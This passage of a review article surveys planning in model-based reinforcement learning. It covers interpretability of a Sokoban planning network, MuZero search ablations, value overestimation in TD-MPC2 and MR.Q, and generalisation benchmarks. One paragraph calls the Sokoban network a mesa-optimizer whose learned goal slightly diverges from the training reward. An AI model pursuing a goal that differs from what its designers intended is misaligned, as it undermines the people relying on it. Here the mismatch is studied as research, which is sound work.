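In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined how a similar network builds its plans. They found that 59 of its 96 channels, each a grid of values covering the board, store planned paths. The network extends these paths forward from boxes and backward from targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and remove it. When two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

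The team tested this account by changing the network. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. By changing the box-path channels, the team made the agent take a different action of their choice in 86 per cent of cases. Making the path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong let the agent solve a 40x40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10x10 boards.

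*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, presented at ICLR 2026, calls the network a mesa-optimizer. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced this term in 2019 for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Training, which is an optimisation process, has produced a second optimisation process, whose goal may differ from the one the designers intended.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a small difference of this kind. The training reward deducts 0.1 points for every step, but the path channels don't represent a plan's length. The network usually prefers shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. The difference is harmless here, but it makes the label debatable. The network clearly builds and discards plans, but it chooses partly based on which path forms first, and the presentation describes what the team identified as only "sort of" a value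 function.

These results weaken the argument that a network would have to imitate tree search, using an enormous amount of computation. The Sokoban network learned a different method that suits its structure. But that structure closely matches the puzzle, and Bush et al. leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

The results also don't show that MuZero's policy prior plans. Hamrick and colleagues used a related DRC network in Sokoban, but only as the dynamics function, which predicts what follows an imagined action. When the agent acts without search, it doesn't run that function and chooses its move using only the encoder, a non-recurrent residual network, and the policy output. Bush et al. also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a residual network, so MuZero's prior might plan too, but Hamrick and colleagues did not examine its internal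 activity.

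## Whether planning helps in situations the agent was not trained for

The usual argument that planning helps with generalisation is that a learned policy only repeats what it learned in training, while a planner can predict the results of its actions. Hamrick and colleagues tested this hypothesis, the third in their paper, on agents that had finished training.

### A perfect model

The team replaced the learned model in MuZero's tree search with the simulator but kept the agents' learned policy prior and value function. The table gives the rank correlation between reward and the number of simulations at test time for the seven tasks other than Go.

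| Task | Learned model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | −0.23 | 0.97 |
| Sokoban | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Acrobot | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Cheetah | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Humanoid | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Minipacman | −0.39 | 0.46 |
| Hero | −0.12 | 0.08 |

With the simulator, more search reliably helped on every task except Hero. But searches of 25, 125 and 625 simulations beat the agents' usual performance by a median of only about 2 percentage points.

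Ms. Pacman was the exception, where the agent's score more than doubled with 625 simulations. Some of this gain may come from hidden information, because the simulator tracks when the ghosts will become dangerous again. Hamrick et al. therefore warn that a realistic model might achieve less.

The small median is partly a ceiling effect. The Sokoban agents already solved 96 per cent of their puzzles, so even perfect planning could add only 4 percentage points. The test also used the same tasks as training, so it measured how well the policy and value function work with a better model, not how well the agent copes with a new environment.

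### Searching without the policy prior

Hamrick et al. then replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version does not use the policy prior. It picks the action with the highest value found beneath it in the search tree, whereas MCTS averages those values.

Any amount of this search sharply lowered scores, even when it ran on the simulator. This is surprising in Sokoban, for example, where the agent has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one once. The simulator predicts the results perfectly, and the agent only has to choose the position its value function rates highest. Yet it did much worse than an agent that drew its actions from the policy prior without searching.

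When the model is perfect, the errors must come from the value function. It learned from positions the agent reached in training, so its estimates are least reliable after moves the policy would avoid. Breadth-first search tries all of these moves, and taking the maximum estimated value favours the moves that the value function overestimates most.

For example, suppose an agent has five possible moves. The best is worth 0.8, and the agent estimates this correctly. The other four are worth 0.5 each, but they are unfamiliar, so the agent's estimate for each is independently either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. The chance that at least one of them looks better than the best move is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94 per cent. MCTS is less likely to choose one of these four moves because the prior steers its search away from them.

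The experiment changed the use of the prior, the averaging and the final choice at once, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. Hamrick et al. expect the same problem in any planner, not just breadth-first search, that relies on the value function without the prior when rewards are sparse. They also note that MCTS with a depth limit approaches the breadth-first result as its search budget grows, so very long searches could run into the same errors.

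### New mazes

In the most direct test of generalisation, the team trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on others. Some tests used new mazes from the same random generator. The rest used the game's standard maze, which is hand-designed to resemble Ms. Pacman and has a different pattern of ghosts.

With the learned model, scores on both kinds of maze rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. Planning with the simulator raised scores somewhat more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the test mazes. Even with the simulator, scores had begun to fall by the time the search reached 3,125 simulations, which Hamrick and colleagues again attribute to errors in the value function and the policy prior.

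In the team's statistical analysis of the simulator results, the number of different mazes used in training accounted for about three times as much of the variation in scores as the search budget did.

This is good evidence that search could not make up for narrow training in Minipacman. However, Minipacman is a single toy game, and deeper search had already made training worse in it. Planning might be more likely to help in a puzzle game with new levels.

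The simulator also removes a difficulty for real agents, whose learned models have to generalise too. *Before We Adapt* (2026) reports that Dyna-Q and TD-MPC agents given their position and direction as input predicted less accurately in rooms they hadn't trained in. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) gives examples in which the physics of a task changed and a model that hadn't been updated predicted a higher return for the worse of two plans. Updating only the part of the model that predicts what happens next made it rank the plans correctly again.

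### What does the model add?

Hamrick and colleagues see a puzzle in these results. If the policy and value function don't generalise to a new situation, search does badly even with a perfect model. But if they do generalise, the agent may be able to act well without a model. The researchers suggest that better abstractions, and policies whose structure reflects how the world works, may matter at least as much as better models.

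The puzzle is less severe if generalisation is a matter of degree, because a policy and value function may be good enough to guide a search but still make mistakes that the search can correct. The maze results fit this, since the simulator helped most when agents had trained on few mazes. There may also be better ways to search in a changed environment. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (Tamassia and Böhmer, 2025) reports that a few simple changes to AlphaZero greatly improved its performance in such environments, even with small search budgets.

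### Value errors in later agents

Later work found the same weakness in TD-MPC2, a leading agent for controlling simulated robots. TD-MPC2 uses model-predictive control, and scores many short sequences of actions with its learned model. The score of a sequence of N steps is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γᴺQ

where n = N, the r terms are predicted rewards and Q is the value function's estimate of everything that follows. N is usually 3, so on a long task most of the score comes from Q.

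TD-MPC2's planner chooses the actions that the agent takes and learns from, but the value function is trained to evaluate a separate policy network. The training target for an action's value is r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the policy would take there. If the planner rarely takes that action, the agent has little data to correct a wrong estimate of its value.

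Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured the resulting errors. TD-MPC2 overestimated values by 15 per cent when making a one-legged robot stand (4 action dimensions), by 231 per cent when making a dog trot (36 dimensions), and by 2,159 per cent when making a humanoid run (61 dimensions).

Hamrick et al. use a small example to explain why such errors in value estimates last. An agent can end in a good state or in a bad one that it overrates. From one starting point, planning finds the good state's real reward of 10, so the agent always goes there and never learns that the other state is bad. From another starting point, the same wrong estimate leads it to the bad state. An agent that followed its value estimates without planning would have gone to the bad state early on and corrected the estimate.

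Lin and colleagues added a training term that keeps the policy close to the actions the planner took. This reduced the overestimation and more than doubled average performance on 14 humanoid tasks, but improved it only slightly on seven other high-dimensional tasks.

### When search makes an agent worse

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, question the idea that inaccurate models are the main obstacle to planning. They begin with a chain of states in which one action moves the agent forward and every other action leads to a dead end. Only the end of the chain gives a reward. The agent has a perfect model and a perfect value function, and it searches by sampling random sequences of actions. With A actions, m sequences and n steps, the chance that at least one sequence avoids the dead end is

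1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With 10 actions and 1,000 sequences sampled uniformly at random, the probability of sampling one particular sequence is 0.63 for three steps but one in ten million for ten steps. Yet the agent could solve the task without search by always choosing the action with the highest value.

The example is deliberately extreme, because practical planners don't sample uniformly. If a policy prior gave the right action a probability of 0.9 at every step, about 35 per cent of ten-step sequences would succeed, and a search that sampled 1,000 sequences would almost certainly find a successful one. The calculation is therefore better evidence for Hamrick et al.'s point that search needs guidance than against long plans in general.

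Chang and colleagues then compared TD-MPC2 with MR.Q, an agent that learns a similar model but uses it only to improve its internal representations. They added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2. MR.Q's model made smaller prediction errors than TD-MPC2's on 13 of the 17 tasks, but the planner made MR.Q worse on 16 tasks and improved TD-MPC2 on 12. On the humanoid standing task, the planner lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

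Adding search caused MR.Q to overestimate values on nearly every task. Search helped only on the task with the least overestimation. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its errors were large on the tasks where search hurt performance.

To reduce the overestimation, Chang and colleagues trained ten value functions and used the lowest estimate, both in the training targets and in planning, so an action no longer looks attractive when only some of the ten overestimate its value. They call the new agent MRS.Q. The table gives average scores on four groups of simulated robot tasks. Gym scores are relative to those of an older agent, and the other scores are divided by 1,000.

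| Agent | Gym | DeepMind Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The change clearly makes search less harmful. With only two value functions, MRS.Q lost 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on the humanoid tasks with hands. But the humanoid tasks are the only ones where MRS.Q clearly beats MR.Q, which doesn't use search. On Gym the uncertainty ranges overlap, and on the Control Suite MRS.Q does slightly worse despite needing far more computation. The ablation study also has no agent with ten value functions and no search, so some of the gain may come from the better value estimates alone.

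Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, address the same problem by lowering a plan's score when several value functions disagree about it.

### Why search data helped MuZero

Search during data collection helped MuZero on most tasks but harmed MR.Q. The difference in their training targets is a likely reason, though no experiment compares the two agents directly.

Full MuZero trains its policy to imitate the search, so the policy stays close to the behaviour that produced the data. Its value target, built from real rewards and the search's value estimate, also follows that behaviour. MR.Q doesn't train its policy to imitate the search, and its value target doesn't follow the behaviour that produced the data. Chang and colleagues note that computing value targets by search would remove this mismatch, but would take about 256 times as many searches with their default settings. MuZero avoids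 these extra searches by storing the results of each search when it acts.

Two other papers fit this interpretation. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) attributes the mismatch to policies that aren't constrained to stay close to the planner. In *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* (2019), Hamrick and other colleagues trained an agent's value function towards the values found by search. A version that used search mainly to gather data did worse than the full agent.

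Imitation can't be the whole explanation, though, because MuZero's Data variant succeeded on Minipacman and Hero without imitating the full search that chose its actions. Its failure in Sokoban does fit that explanation.

The evidence from robot control is mixed too. Lin and colleagues found that a policy trained only to imitate the planner did almost as well as their main method on two tasks. But on three of the four groups of tasks, MRS.Q beat three agents that pull the policy towards the planner. Chang and colleagues suggest that the planner's choices change too quickly during training to be a good target. Serra-Gomez and colleagues got better results from partial imitation than from full imitation or none.

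### New levels and new tasks

Hamrick and several colleagues later tested generalisation more broadly in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker et al., 2021). They trained agents on 500 levels of each of the 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically, and tested them on unseen levels.

One study compared MuZero with a model-free agent that uses Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of each action. The two agents shared code and network design. A third agent used Q-learning and also learned a five-step model, but did not plan with it. Some versions of the agents had an extra self-supervised objective, such as reconstructing the screen image or predicting their own future hidden states.

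| Agent | Average score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning with a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| Q-learning with a model and image reconstruction | 0.54 |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with prediction of hidden states | 0.64 |

MuZero beat Q-learning by 0.14, but learning a model without planning accounted for 0.09 of that. With image reconstruction, planning added only 0.03 over model learning alone. Better representations therefore account for much of MuZero's success on new levels.

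Anand and colleagues conclude that planning improves generalisation, but they count training losses based on a model as planning, as well as search when acting. Their MuZero agent searched in both training and testing, so the 0.05 gap between it and Q-learning with a model doesn't isolate the effect of test-time search. Their conclusion doesn't necessarily contradict Hamrick et al., who had already found that search during training produces a better policy, and who doubted whether search at test time can make up for a policy's failures in unfamiliar situations.

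The two studies also agree that training on more varied levels helps an agent on new ones. Increasing the number of training levels from 10 to 500 raised MuZero's score on new levels from 0.07 to 0.50, while its score on the training levels stayed at about 0.72. MuZero still did poorly on new levels of Maze, the Procgen game most like the Minipacman test. It scored 0.58 on its training mazes and −0.25 on new ones, which is below the benchmark's minimum reference score.

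Planning could also lower scores when the model was poor. In the game Fruitbot, MuZero scored 0.31 on new levels, while Q-learning scored 0.69. Image reconstruction raised MuZero's score to 0.57, which suggests that errors in its model had been making the search worse.

New tasks were harder than new levels. In Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, Anand and colleagues trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks and tested them on others.

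| Agent | 10 training tasks | New tasks | 45 training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 55.9% | 10.8% |
| MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 77.2% | 17.7% |

MuZero did better than Q-learning but still failed most of the new tasks, and self-supervision didn't reliably help. A new task has a new reward, which the agent can't predict, so even a perfect model of the arm's movements wouldn't be enough to determine which ones earn reward. Hamrick et al. also suspect that MuZero's model represents mainly what mattered for the training tasks.

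### Learning about the world before the task

If a model learned for one task captures too little of the world, one remedy might be to let the agent explore before giving it a task. Walker, Vértes and colleagues, including Hamrick, tested this in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023), using a self-supervised MuZero and a matching Q-learning agent. The agents first explored, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and then trained briefly on real tasks.

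In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft with 22 achievements, the team tried each combination of model-based and model-free learning. The score depends on how often the agent unlocks each achievement, with extra weight for difficult ones.

| Exploration | Training on the tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Model-based | 16.4 |
| Model-based | Model-free | 8.8 |
| Model-free | Model-based | 6.2 |
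| Model-free | Model-free | 6.7 |
| None | Model-based | 4.4 |

The model-based agent did best by a wide margin, although human experts score 50.5. The team then reset parts of the agent after exploration to see which held useful knowledge. Performance fell when they reset the model and fell further when they also reset the policy prior. This partially answers Hamrick et al.'s puzzle, because the model added something the policy didn't. However, these agents kept learning in the new task, so the result doesn't show that planning helps without further training.

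The benefit also depended on how similar the two environments were. In Meta-World, where the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, model-based exploration gave only a small early advantage over starting from scratch, and model-free exploration seemed to slow learning. Walker and colleagues suggest that the agent could reuse what it had learned about the robot arm but not about the objects.

*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026), a robotics study, is more favourable to using a model at test time. It compares three types of robot controller that learn to predict the future. They performed almost equally on familiar tasks. On an unfamiliar sorting task, after training on videos of it that didn't include the robot's actions, the best controller that modelled the future while acting succeeded 87.8 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a controller that used future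 prediction only in training. This supports using a model at test time more than it supports search, because the controller predicted one future rather than comparing several possible actions.
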